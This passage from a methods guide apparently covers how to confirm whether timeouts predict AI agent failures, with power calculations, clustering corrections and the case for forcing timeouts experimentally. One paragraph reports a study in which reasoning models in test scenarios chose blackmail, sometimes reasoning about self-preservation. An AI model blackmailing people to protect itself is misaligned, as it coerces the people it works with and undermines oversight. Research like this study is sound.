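Splitting the record of 12 failures would leave about six for selecting indicators and six for estimating their effects. It makes more sense to use all 12 for the screen and collect new runs for the estimate. This is still sample splitting, but the second sample takes no failures from the screen. Until the new runs are collected, the team can publish the four counts behind each indicator and warn that the apparent effect is likely to be too large.

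### Plan for a gap half as large

An inflated first estimate also makes the follow-up study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a drug that seems to cut the rate of an event to 0.65 of its usual value, so a trial with 500 patients seems sufficient. If the true figure is 0.92, the trial will probably fail. The number of events needed is proportional to 1/(log ratio)², so detecting the true effect would take about 27 times as many events.

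In the screen, 7 of 40 runs with a timeout failed (17.5%), compared with 5 of 360 without one (1.4%), a gap of 16.1 percentage points. The team plans for half that gap, so it assumes failure rates of 9.4% with a timeout and 1.4% without one. These rates give an odds ratio of 7.4, close to the shrunken estimate with t = 1.

For an 80% chance of confirming the association with a one-sided exact test at 2.5%, the team needs about this many fresh runs:

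| True gap | Observing runs as they come | Setting the indicator in half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| As large as observed | 260 | 120 |
| Half as large | 650 | 280 |

The middle column assumes that a tenth of new runs have a timeout, as before. With a gap half as large, about 65 of 650 runs would have a timeout, and about six of those would fail. About eight of the other 585 runs would also fail. If the team trusted the original gap and stopped at 260 runs, it would have only about a 40% chance of confirming the association.

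These figures treat the runs as independent. The safest way to make them so is to attempt each of 650 new tasks once. Suppose the team instead attempts each task five times, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. If timeouts also affect all or none of a task's attempts, the requirement grows by a factor of up to 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to about 1,430 runs. Reusing the original 80 tasks would be worse, because any coincidence between their features and their difficulty would recur. The team should also name the indicator and the test in advance. If it tests both shortlisted indicators, it must correct for making two tests and collect somewhat more runs.

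### Observe again, or set the indicator on purpose

Observing new runs shows whether timeouts still accompany failures, which is enough if the team only wants an alarm. To learn whether preventing timeouts would prevent failures, the team has to control when timeouts occur. It could attempt each of 28 new tasks ten times, forcing a timeout in five randomly chosen attempts and preventing timeouts in the other five, for a total of 280 runs. Task difficulty is then the same in both groups, and the experiment needs fewer runs than observation because half of its runs have a timeout, instead of a tenth.

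A marker that often precedes bad behaviour may have little effect on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied reasoning models in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned self-preservation, so the researchers regenerated it repeatedly until such statements no longer appeared. The decision to blackmail hardly changed. The effect on the distribution of outcomes was about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no change.

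Setting an indicator is harder when it is the agent's own earlier action. A team might delete a mistake from the transcript and let the agent continue, but the mistake may also have changed files. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that editing only the transcript measures only the effect of what the agent sees. To measure the whole effect, the team must restart from a point before the mistake and let both the transcript and the files develop from there. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that agents did worse after researchers removed an error from the record but not from the environment.

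Forced timeouts may not reproduce the conditions of natural ones, which may occur mostly during heavy commands that are risky anyway. If new observations confirm that timeouts are associated with failures, but forcing timeouts doesn't change the failure rate, timeouts can still serve as a warning sign, and the team should look for what causes both.
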